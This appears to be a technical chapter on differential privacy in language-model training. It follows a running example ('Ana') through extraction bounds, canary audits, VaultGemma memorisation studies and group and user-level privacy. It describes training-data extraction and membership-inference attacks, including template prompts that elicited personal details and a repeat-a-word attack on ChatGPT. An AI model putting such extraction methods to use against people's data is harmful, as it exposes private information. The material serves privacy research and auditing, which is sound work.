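An attacker who wants Ana's phone number has to find one value among millions. Let κ be the chance of getting the secret right without a model trained on it. If the attacker may submit a list of m guesses, κ is the chance that the best such list contains the secret. Che and colleagues prove that no extraction attack succeeds with probability above 1 − f(κ). If δ is zero, this becomes

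$$\text{success}\;\le\;\min\big(e^{\varepsilon}\kappa,\;\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)\big)$$

These are the limits on membership inference with κ in place of the false-positive rate, because a lucky guess plays the role of a false positive in the proof. Each number Ana might have corresponds to the set of models from which the attack would produce that number. A model trained without her advertisement contains no trace of her actual number, so the attack finds it only by luck, with an average probability of at most κ. Training on the advertisement can raise the probability of any set of models from α to at most 1 − f(α), so the same limit applies to each number. Since the curve of 1 − f flattens as α grows, averaging over all the possible numbers gives at most 1 − f(κ).

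The idea comes from work on reconstruction, which is the recovery of a whole training example from a model. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proved the limit e^ε κ for an attacker who knows every training example except one. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, then derived the form 1 − f(κ) for reconstruction and for inferring a single attribute. Che and colleagues extended it to attackers who adapt their prompts as they go and submit several guesses. They also proved that the limit is tight, meaning that no stricter limit could hold for every DP algorithm. Arbitrarily close to any given κ, there is a value at which some algorithm with the same guarantee leaks exactly as much as the limit allows.

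If the seven digits of Ana's number are random, κ is 10⁻⁷. At ε = 2, ignoring δ, the probability that a single guess is correct is then at most about 7 in ten million, and the probability that a list of 1,000 guesses contains the number is at most about 0.07%.

The name of Ana's employer is much less safe. Suppose all of her text forms one privacy unit, and somebody who knows her town could already name her employer with probability 0.3. The limit on their chance of naming it is then about 0.90. The Gaussian curve for μ = 0.5 lowers that limit to 0.49, which is still well above 0.3.

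The baseline κ accounts for everything the attacker knows, which in this proof includes the rest of the training data. If the privacy unit is Ana's own writing, the rest of the data includes Ben's reply about her surgery. κ is then close to 1, so the bound doesn't meaningfully limit what her writing can reveal about the surgery.

### How unpredictable a secret has to be

Min-entropy measures how hard a secret is to guess. It is H = −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the likeliest value, so a fair coin toss has one bit. Che and colleagues turn the extraction limit into a rule: ε-DP keeps the success of m guesses below a risk τ of up to one half whenever

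$$H\;\ge\;\varepsilon\log_2 e+\log_2(m/\tau)$$

At ε = 2, a secret needs about 9.5 bits to keep a single guess's chance of success below 1%, of which 2.9 bits offset ε and 6.6 come from the 1% limit. Each further unit of ε adds 1.44 bits to this requirement, and each doubling of the number of guesses adds one bit. The table gives the limits for one guess, ignoring δ.

| Secret | Min-entropy | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
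|---|---|---|---|
| An evenly balanced yes-or-no fact | 1 bit | 93% | 99.98% |
| Day and month of birth | 8.5 bits | 2.0% | 99.97% |
| Last four digits of a phone number, the rest being known | 13.3 bits | 0.07% | 30% |
| Seven random digits | 23.3 bits | 0.00007% | 0.03% |

A budget of 8 therefore protects Ana's number from a stranger, but gives little assurance against someone who knows its first three digits. Secrets that people choose usually have less min-entropy than their length suggests, because some choices are popular.

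The rule also matters for testing. Auditors often plant an invented secret, called a canary, in the training data and try to extract it afterwards. If the canary is easy to guess, extracting it doesn't prove that the model leaked it. In one of Che and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with four guesses recovered a 2.5-bit canary 41% of the time from a mechanism that satisfied ε = 1. The attacker recovered a random ten-bit canary about 1% of the time. Che and colleagues also fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with ε = 4. Guessing without access to the trained model reproduced 32% of the canaries whose min-entropy was below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. The private model leaked no canaries of either kind.

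### Why a clean audit does not rule out extraction

Most audits of memorisation rely on loss or perplexity. They can flag a text as memorised even when nobody can extract it. Training on Ana's advertisement may make the correct digits of her number slightly more probable, but not enough to distinguish them from wrong ones. An auditor who already has the number can detect the change, but a stranger can't tell which of many plausible completions is hers.

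*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found this pattern in training without DP. Of the 1,000 texts that a strong attack rated most likely to have been in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, 713 had been. None could be extracted with reasonable effort. Even the most exposed text would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

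The opposite failure, in which a loss-based score misses text that an attacker can extract, is more dangerous. The score measures only how well the model predicts the text along its original wording, but an attacker can use any prompt. A model might predict Ana's number poorly after the words of her advertisement and still produce it in response to a very different prompt. ChatGPT, for instance, unexpectedly output training data when asked to repeat a word forever. A clean score therefore shows only that prompting with the original wording is unlikely to extract the text.

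Che and colleagues planted several kinds of leak in models with about 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the audits they ran detected them all. They also tested unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular content. In all four combinations of model and unlearning method, the usual check indicated that a planted secret was gone, but another way of extracting it still worked in at least 81% of attempts. Only someone who controls how the model is trained or served can completely hide a leak from loss-based scores, so this is more of a worry with a dishonest developer than a careless one.

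Successful extraction is better evidence of membership. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that extracting a text implies it was in the training data, though a text can be in the training data without being extractable. Extraction is convincing evidence for a long passage from a novel, but much less so for a birthday, which the attacker may have guessed.

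DP limits extraction, and it also limits how much one text can change a loss-based score. For any score between 0 and 1, adding one text to the training data can change the average score by at most tanh(ε/2), ignoring δ.

### Do budgets of 8 or 10 mean anything?

*How to DP-fy ML* rates privacy guarantees as strong up to ε = 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak above that. It acknowledges that the target of 10 is widely used but undocumented. Ponomareva and colleagues use the same tiers for synthetic data and call a guarantee above 10 vacuous on its own. Nothing in the mathematics changes at 10. The single-pair limit is already nearly useless at that level, since it allows an attacker to tell two equally likely values apart more than 99.99% of the time.

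Critics conclude that such guarantees are mostly nominal. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* argues that a large budget makes it necessary to measure leakage afterwards, which the formal guarantee was mainly meant to avoid. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes Dwork and colleagues' own warning that reasoning about the meaning of DP "becomes unsound when ε is large". The critics prefer a version of k-anonymity, which hides each person among at least k similar records in a published table. It's hard to see how that would work for a language model's parameters.

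Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, replies that the same ε can mean very different things depending on the number of possible answers, so a budget that looks too high for a yes-or-no question may be tolerable for one with thousands of answers. Her example is a survey in which people randomise their own replies. With two possible answers and ε = 1.1, a person gives the true one 75% of the time. If the question is which of 3,790 emoji they used, they give the true answer only 0.08% of the time at the same ε, and reaching 75% requires an ε of about 9.3.

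However, the example assumes that the attacker knows very little. At the larger budget, someone who had already narrowed the choice to two emoji could pick the right one 87.5% of the time. Reconstruction also depends on what the attacker already knows. Balle and colleagues found that budgets far too large to stop membership inference still prevented them from reconstructing training images. They also proved that ε can grow with the number of dimensions and still prevent reconstruction, provided it grows more slowly. These results suggest that even a large budget can keep an attacker from recovering Ana's posts word for word, but they offer no such assurance for a single guessable fact in one of them.

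Defenders also point out that real attackers know less than the definition assumes. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) proves that large budgets can protect against an attacker who is unsure what else is in the dataset, especially if the records are similar to one another. Social media text fits both conditions poorly, because anyone can scrape many of the same public pages and unusual posts are common.

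Measured leakage is usually well below the theoretical limit. *How to DP-fy ML* reports that the gap is large when attackers see only the final model's predictions, and that one language model trained with ε = 320 was 15 times less vulnerable to extraction than an ordinary one. A guarantee of e³²⁰ is too weak to explain that reduction, so the clipping and noise must account for it. The guide adds that ordinary techniques against overfitting sometimes protect against membership inference about as well as DP with a large ε. Che and colleagues detected no memorisation in models fine-tuned with budgets from 0.05 to 16, but they note that the limit on their score exceeds 0.96 above ε = 4, so detecting none at those budgets hardly tests the limit.

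The critics are right about the single (ε, δ) pair and about facts that are easy to guess, but they overstate their case if they mean that DP-SGD at ε = 8 guarantees nothing. Where the Gaussian curve fits, an attack with a 1% false positive rate can have a true positive rate of at most 26%. That limit is weak, but it also applies to attacks not yet invented. Kulynych and colleagues make a similar point about the 2020 US census, whose state-level release has an ε of 10.6. Under a standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points, while the full curve limits the increase to at most 52.

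Cyffers thinks the choice of adjacent datasets deserves more scrutiny than the exact budget. The tiers in *How to DP-fy ML* apply when the unit is a user, or when each user contributes at most one example. Ana's text fills 12 sequences, so a model trained with ε = 8 per sequence does not give her the "reasonable" protection that the guide associates with ε = 8.

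## What have attacks on privately trained models found?

VaultGemma is the natural model to attack, because Google pretrained it with DP (pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a broad collection of text) and published its parameters. According to Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, it was the largest open model pretrained with DP when it was released in September 2025. It seems to have no successor yet, since *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) and a late November audit of fine-tuned models both still use it as their example of private pretraining.

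### Google's own test

Google's team tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text, spread evenly over the sources. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each sample and compared its continuation with the next 50. A continuation counted as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if it was within 10% of the original. *VaultGemma* reports no detectable memorisation of either kind, although every non-private Gemma model had a detectable rate. Newer Gemma models memorise less than older ones because Google has changed how it trains them, but VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so those changes can't explain its result.

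Finding no memorised passages in a million random samples means the memorisation rate is unlikely to be above about three in a million. However, VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens would make 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so a rate of three in a million would still mean 390,000 memorised passages. Random samples also consist mostly of text that occurs rarely, like Ana's advertisement. The result is reassuring for that kind of text, but it is weak evidence about text with many copies.

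Privacy cost VaultGemma a good deal of ability, as these percentage scores show:

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a description continues | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
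| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

GPT-2 clearly beats VaultGemma on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, so Google is a little generous in saying that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. On ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

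The largest gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is in general knowledge, where DP should hurt most. In *VaultGemma*'s launch announcement, Amer Sinha and Ryan McKenna explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. DP-SGD limits the learning of rare facts, whether the fact is Ana's phone number or the birthplace of a minor composer. Gemma 3's newer training recipe and different data probably account for some of the gap.

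### Text with many copies

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for the text most likely to leak. They took 15,000 passages from an existing benchmark based on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text. Each passage is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. The benchmark excludes continuations that just repeat themselves or copy the prompt. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokeniser, 14,460 passages remained.

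| Model | Exact, one try | Within 10%, one try | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not tested |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the passages exactly. When the team asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, it completed 4.3%, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B. Extra tries helped about as much against the private model as against the ordinary one.

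VaultGemma's rate of exact completions is 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's, but it's hard to say how much of that is due to DP. Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters, and larger models memorise more. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size but had different training data.

None of this contradicts Google's finding of zero or the privacy guarantee. VaultGemma's privacy budget covers one sequence at a time. For a passage that appears in five sequences, group privacy allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and for one that appears in 50 there is effectively no limit. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that VaultGemma does not guarantee protection against their attacks, and write that it does not provide it either.

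Five copies alone would not explain many exact completions, though. If a model trained without a passage had a one-in-a-billion chance of completing it, multiplying that chance by 22,000 would raise it to only about 1 in 45,000. So most of the completed passages are probably either easy to predict or present in many more than five of VaultGemma's sequences. The second explanation is plausible because VaultGemma's training data are far larger than the Pile.

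VaultGemma seems to have memorized some of the passages and predicted others without having seen them. When given half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that software uses as a fingerprint for a file, it produced the other half. That half would be impossible to guess, so the model almost certainly learned it from its training data. It also completed template code that Apple's development software puts into new iPhone apps, which is much more predictable. Diwan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models can complete text verbatim without having trained on it. They couldn't check which passages were in VaultGemma's training data because they had no access to it. Google could check by searching the data for the 1,100 passages and counting the sequences that contain each one.

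They also tried to get personal details without knowing any training text. They filled six templates, such as "Email address of {name} is", with ten common first names and sent 200 queries. They matched details in two of the answers to real people through a web search. In the example they show, the model gave an employee's full name, employer, genuine email address and a phone number, of which they report confirming only the country code.

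This is weak evidence of memorisation, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. An employer may publish its staff's contact details on many pages, and anyone who knows its address format can guess an email address from a name. The 1% rate is also hard to interpret. Six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so repeating a prompt would only produce the same answer. Neither attack gives Ana much reason to worry about a number she posted once.

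### Planting secrets

Auditors who train the model themselves know exactly what was in the data. They plant canaries, the invented secrets introduced earlier, and hold back similar ones for comparison. A common score, exposure, comes from *The Secret Sharer*. If U is the set of possible secrets and the auditor ranks them by how likely the model finds them, then

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|U|-\log_2(\text{rank of the planted secret})$$

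Suppose an auditor plants a four-digit locker code for Ana. If the model ranks the code first of the 10,000 possible codes, the code's exposure is 13.3 bits. If the code ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1 bit. A model that has learned nothing about the code ranks it at random, so the average exposure is about 1.44 bits.

Canaries can also show that a stated ε is too low. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

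$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If an attack flags 30% of planted canaries and 1% of those held back from training, the true ε is at least about 3.4. This calculation uses rates averaged over many training runs, so an audit of a single run needs a correction. An attack that finds nothing proves very little, because it may be a poor attack. The size of an audit also limits what it can prove. With 200 held-back canaries and no false alarms, the real false-positive rate could still be 1.5%, so even a perfect attack could only show that ε is at least about 4.2.

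In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used canaries to study the effect of repetition. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary training examples, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models in three ways: normally, with clipped gradients but no noise, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. They always used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their attacker knows the text before a canary and prompts the model for the missing value.

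| Model | 10 copies, ordinary | 10 copies, clipping only | 50 copies, ordinary | 50 copies, clipping only | Any number, DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | 2.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% | 40.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% |

Clipping delayed extraction in some models but increased it in Gemma 3 at 50 copies. Under DP-SGD, all 9,600 extraction attempts failed, and sampling ten answers for each canary also extracted nothing.

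The guarantee does not imply this result. It applies to one training example, so for a value with 50 copies the formal bound is a factor of e^250. The noise evidently protected the canaries much better than group privacy guarantees, but this may be partly because the private models had learned so little. On MNLI, a three-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another, private VaultGemma got 32% right, no better than guessing, and private Llama got 47%.

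Noor and colleagues' separate audit is more convincing because they tuned the training settings for each model. Gemma 2 2B trained with ε = 8 still sorted 87% of news articles correctly, compared with 93% without DP, and it leaked no canaries, even when each appeared 50 times in the training data. The leakage test used 80 canaries and three training runs, so it could have missed a leakage rate of about 1%.

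In the same audit, VaultGemma with ordinary fine-tuning leaked 96% of the canaries that had ten copies, although it leaked none of them under the settings in the table. Its apparent resistance came from those settings rather than from its private pretraining.

### Names in hospital letters

Leakage of real personal data is harder to measure, because an attacker can guess some of it. Szep and colleagues also tested DP using about 26,000 German discharge letters. They gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and counted how often its answer contained any name from the dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning, a Llama model with one billion parameters produced 1,562 such names on average over several runs. With DP at ε = 6, the average was 327. The model's score for writing follow-up plans fell slightly, from 0.719 to 0.701.

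When the team also supplied the first letter of each name, the difference was much smaller. The model produced 9,835 names after ordinary fine-tuning and 7,013 after fine-tuning with DP. It had produced 9,638 before any fine-tuning, presumably because common names are easy to guess from an initial. The team concludes that measurable leakage persists, but the 7,013 names are poor evidence of a leak because the model produced more before fine-tuning. Without the first letter, a Llama model with eight billion parameters produced the correct name 13 times both before fine-tuning and after private fine-tuning.

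Preference training suppressed names more effectively in the larger model. Szep and colleagues trained it to prefer text with the names masked, and the count in the first-letter test fell from 7,564 to 43. This training changes what the model tends to output, but the attack on ChatGPT showed that memorised text can survive that kind of training. The dataset did not show which letters belonged to the same patient, so the team could not explore user-level privacy, and their ε applies to a single training example.

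In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that memorisation during fine-tuning keeps growing long after the model has stopped improving on unseen text, and that it is worse with small datasets and high learning rates. Stopping training early helps, but it helps least with rare, unpredictable strings inside otherwise ordinary text, such as a phone number in a bicycle advertisement.

One proposed method trains a reference model on half of the data and the main model on the other half, and penalises the main model whenever it assigns a token a much higher probability than the reference model does. On student essays and clinical cases, this reduced memorisation to near the level of an untrained model with little loss of ability, whereas DP lost most of the gains from fine-tuning. The method does not provide a DP guarantee, so its protection against untested attacks is uncertain.

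### Strong membership attacks

The strongest membership inference attacks compare the target model with reference models that the attacker has trained. One of these attacks, LiRA, uses some reference models trained with the text in question and some without it, and checks which group the target resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled LiRA up to pretrained models with 10 million to one billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens.

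They measured success by the AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack did better, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, even though the models were trained without DP. One text among billions of tokens probably has too little influence on the model to be easy to detect. They also found that weaker attacks, which skip the compute-heavy reference models, are unreliable.

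Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack. In their tuned audit, Noor and colleagues used a 2026 attack called Window-Based Comparison, which looks for signs of memorisation in short stretches of text. Its AUC against VaultGemma was 0.98 after ordinary fine-tuning, but about 0.50 after private fine-tuning with an ε of 3, 5 or 8.

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report more worrying numbers. They mostly attacked Pythia 1B, an open model trained on the Pile, after fine-tuning it in four ways. Their strongest attacker has a shadow model, which is a model fine-tuned in the same way on other text from the same source. A weaker attacker has only the original Pythia model for comparison. The table gives the average AUCs.

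| Fine-tuning data | Attacker's comparison model | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the pretraining data | Shadow model | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Like the pretraining data | Original model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Unlike the pretraining data | Shadow model | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Unlike the pretraining data | Original model | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude from these results that fine-tuning data leak more when they resemble the pretraining data, even if the model had not seen them before fine-tuning. They also think that ε = 8 leaves a real risk, and recommend very strict budgets, such as an ε below 0.1.

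But some of the figures in the last column are too high to be explained by leakage if the privacy guarantee is correct. Swapping a training text with one from outside changes two units, so the odds of an attack ranking the pair correctly are at most e^(2ε) to 1. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.22 to 1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.55, ignoring δ. The shadow-model attack averages 0.61 and 0.64. When the team fine-tuned all the parameters on code from GitHub, the attack reached 0.80, slightly more than the 0.78 it reached at ε = 8.

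Something else must be contributing to these scores, unless the privacy accounting is wrong. The training texts may have differed systematically from the other texts, or choosing the best attack settings may have inflated the results. The figures for ε = 8 could have the same problem, so they are weak evidence for such a strict budget. The canary tests fit the theory better. At ε = 0.1, average exposure was about 1.44 bits, which is what random ranking would give.

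### The data that private fine-tuning leaves out

Apart from VaultGemma, all the privately fine-tuned models in these experiments started from models pretrained without DP. Private learning works much better when it starts from a model trained on huge amounts of web text. In *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) question whether using that text should count as preserving privacy. They warn that if developers advertise such models as private and the models then leak somebody's details from the web, people may stop trusting DP.

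Private fine-tuning does not remove what the model memorised in pretraining, and attackers can examine an open model's parameters for as long as they like. Marek and colleagues counted the memorised passages from the Pile that Pythia 1B could reproduce before and after private fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with most methods, the model could still reproduce more than 460 of them. Prefix tuning, which trains a set of extra inputs to the model, lowered the number to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

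The guarantee does protect the fine-tuning records, so it can fairly be defended for a clinic's patients. It doesn't help Ana, whose number was in the web text, and neither does the argument that this text was already public.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that public pretraining is as useful as it looks. Standard benchmarks may resemble web text much more than medical or other sensitive records do, so they could exaggerate how much pretraining helps with those records. The best pretrained models are also too large for most people to run themselves, so using one means sending private data to a company's servers, which could be a net loss for privacy.

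VaultGemma partly meets the objection because its pretraining data have their own guarantee, though only per sequence. A developer can cover both stages by fine-tuning it with DP, but the resulting model is not yet very useful. In Noor and colleagues' tuned audit at ε = 5, VaultGemma answered 37% of the MNLI questions correctly, only a little better than guessing. Gemma 3 1B, with the same fine-tuning budget but ordinary pretraining, got 72%.

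## What if a person has many posts, or a post many copies?

A privacy budget covers one unit at a time, so how much it protects Ana depends on how many units contain her text. A developer with a social media corpus could choose any of the units below. The first row assumes a tokeniser like VaultGemma's, which splits numbers into digits.

| Privacy unit | Units her 40 posts occupy | What one unit covers | What it leaves out |
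|---|---|---|---|
| Token | about 12,000 | One digit of her phone number | The other six digits |
| Sequence of 1,024 tokens | 12 | The whole advertisement, if it lands in one sequence | Facts that recur in her other sequences |
| Document, if each post is one | 40 | The whole advertisement | Facts that recur in her other posts |
| User | 1 | Everything she posted from one account | Her other accounts, and other people's posts about her |

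Most posts are short, so one training sequence can hold several of them. At the same ε, per-document privacy would protect Ana's posts as a whole less well than per-sequence privacy, because they make up 40 documents but only 12 sequences. The opposite holds for a novelist whose book is one document that fills hundreds of sequences.

### Packing

Packing means joining short documents and splitting long ones until every sequence has the same length. If posts average 50 tokens, one of VaultGemma's sequences holds about 20 of them, possibly written by 20 strangers. Blanking the sequence removes all 20 posts, so an ε of 2 limits what the model can reveal because of any of them. That limit is enough to protect Ana's phone number, since a model trained with her sequence blanked contains no trace of it.

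Membership inference is harder to limit. Suppose an attacker knows that the 19 strangers' posts were in the training data and wants to know whether Ana's was too. The attacker has to distinguish a model trained on the full sequence from one trained on a sequence with only the strangers' posts. Under VaultGemma's adjacency rule, those sequences are two changes apart (from the full sequence to a blank, then from the blank to the shorter sequence), so the general bound on ε doubles from 2 to 4.

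Packing also makes Ana's protection depend on the order of the files. Her posts fill 12 sequences if the developer stores them together, but they could end up in 40 if the developer shuffles all the posts before packing. Long texts are also split across sequences. A thread of 5,000 tokens occupies five, so if people discuss somebody's divorce throughout the thread, it appears in five units.

Sampling a document repeatedly for training also adds copies. According to *VaultGemma*, the team weighted its source datasets by quality. It sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times, but the maximum was seven. An advertisement like Ana's, if sampled seven times, would be in seven units even though she posted it once.

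### From one unit to many

Group privacy extends a guarantee from one unit to k units by changing them one at a time. Let S₀ be the dataset with all of Ana's sequences, S₁ the same dataset with one of them blank, and S₂ with two blank. Applying the definition of DP twice gives

$$\Pr[A(S_0)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S_2)\in O]+\delta\big)+\delta$$

The budget for two sequences is therefore 2ε, with a slack of (1 + e^ε)δ. After k changes, the budget is kε and the slack is

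$$\delta_k=\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\;\le\;k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

*User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact sum on the left. The expression on the right is simpler and slightly weaker. Some papers give kδ, which is wrong unless ε is zero, because each further change multiplies the accumulated δ from earlier changes by e^ε.

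With VaultGemma's ε of 2 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the conversion gives:

| Sequences | ε | δ, exact sum | δ, simpler bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | 4.7 |

For Ana's 12 sequences, the simpler bound gives a δ above 1, which is no guarantee because no probability exceeds 1. The exact sum gives a δ of 0.46, which is hardly better. With that δ, a leak that would never happen without her text could happen in 46% of training runs.

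Her phone number can stay protected if there are only a few copies of it. At ε = 2, each copy multiplies the limit on the chance that a single guess is right by 7.4. That limit is less than one in a million with one copy, 0.2% with five and 12% with seven. Che and colleagues express the same loss in bits. Each copy uses up 2.9 bits of a secret's min-entropy, and seven random digits have only 23.3 bits.

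These figures are much too pessimistic for DP-SGD. The conversion uses only one pair (ε, δ), so its bound has to hold for every algorithm that satisfies that pair. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) computes the bound from the training procedure instead. Each of Ana's k sequences enters a batch independently with probability q, so the number in a batch follows a binomial distribution. If a batch contains j of them, they can shift the gradient sum by at most jC. A privacy accountant can compute the privacy loss for that random shift and combine the steps as usual. The result is exact for an attacker who sees every noisy sum.

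In one of Ganesh's examples, with 2,000 steps, q = 0.01 and σ = 1, ε grew almost in proportion to the group size k. Under the generic conversion, ε grew exponentially, and a standard software library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

VaultGemma's training samples sequences so sparsely that two of Ana's 12 would share a batch in only about one training run in a hundred. A rough calculation with the estimated sampling rate gives a direct ε between 8 and 10 for all 12, with δ unchanged. That would still be a weak guarantee for the name of her employer, but it would keep a stranger's chance of guessing her phone number in one try well below 1%, even if the number were in all 12 sequences.

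### Copies and deduplication

Che and colleagues found the exact limit for k copies of one text when δ is zero. Their quantity is the most that k copies can change the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of trained models that an auditor's test flags. For one copy it is tanh(ε/2). Treating k copies as one unit with a budget of kε suggests tanh(kε/2), but no algorithm can reach that value once k is 2 or more. The true maximum is

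$$\eta_k=\begin{cases}1-e^{-k\varepsilon/2}, & k\text{ even}\\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{2e^{-(k-1)\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}, & k\text{ odd}\end{cases}$$

Two copies of a text at ε = 1 allow a smaller rise in detection than a single unit at ε = 2. Suppose a test flags 11.9% of models trained without the text. With a single unit at ε = 2, training on the text could raise that to 88.1%. With ε = 1, the test can flag at most 32.4% of models trained with one copy, leaving at least 67.6% unflagged. Adding the second copy can shrink the unflagged share by at most a factor of e, to 24.9%. The test can therefore flag at most 75.1% of models trained with both copies, a rise of 63 percentage points instead of 76.

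The limit is exact because an algorithm that publishes a suitably noisy count of the copies reaches it. At ordinary privacy budgets, though, it differs little from the cruder limit. For five copies at ε = 2, the exact limit is 0.996 and the cruder one is 0.9999.

Having fewer copies helps much more. Deduplication, which means removing repeated text before training, can turn seven units back into one, provided the developer doesn't repeat the document when weighting the sources. But Che and colleagues point out that deduplication only partly reduces memorisation.

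Social media is full of copies that a filter for identical documents would miss. Carla might quote Ana's advertisement under a comment of her own, or someone might repost it with a different heading. A filter for near-duplicates would probably catch the repost, but it would be less likely to catch a friend's message that says Ana is selling her bicycle and gives the same seven digits. Deduplication also does nothing about facts that Ana repeats in different words, such as where she works, because those posts are not copies of each other.

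Carla's quotation is a problem for user-level privacy too. Like Ben's reply about the surgery, it counts as its author's data, so it stays in the dataset when Ana's text is removed.

### Making the person the unit

Someone can detect that a person's writing was in the training data without having any of the posts the developer used. The attacks in *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* need only a few samples of the person's writing and the ability to query the fine-tuned model. For example, someone with a few of Ana's emails could try this on a model trained on her posts. The attacks work best against people whose text is unusual or who contributed a lot of it.

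To protect everything from one person, developers usually begin with contribution bounding, which caps the number of examples per person at some k. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compared two ways of training after that:

1. Sample examples. The developer clips each example's gradient as in ordinary DP-SGD and adds enough noise to cover k examples together. If all of Ana's examples land in one batch, they can move the sum by up to kC.
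2. Sample people. The developer picks people at random, averages the gradients of up to k examples from each, and clips each person's average to C. Ana can then move the sum by at most C.

Sampling people works best when each person writes about many things. The gradients from their posts then point in different directions and partly cancel, so the average is shorter and the developer can use a smaller C and add less noise. In the best case, averaging k gradients shortens them by a factor of √k. If everything Ana wrote pushed the model in the same direction, averaging wouldn't shorten her gradients, and sampling examples would probably need less noise. Sampling people also lets the developer draw a new selection of her posts each time, whereas sampling examples permanently discards any posts over the cap.

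Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 136 million examples by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and separately on a collection of news articles. They compared sampling people with sampling examples, and both methods computed the same number of gradients. On Stack Overflow, sampling people did at least as well in every setting, with the largest gains at small ε and with a lot of computing power. It also did better in many of the news settings. Both methods always improved on the model without fine-tuning, so the data was still useful under user-level privacy.

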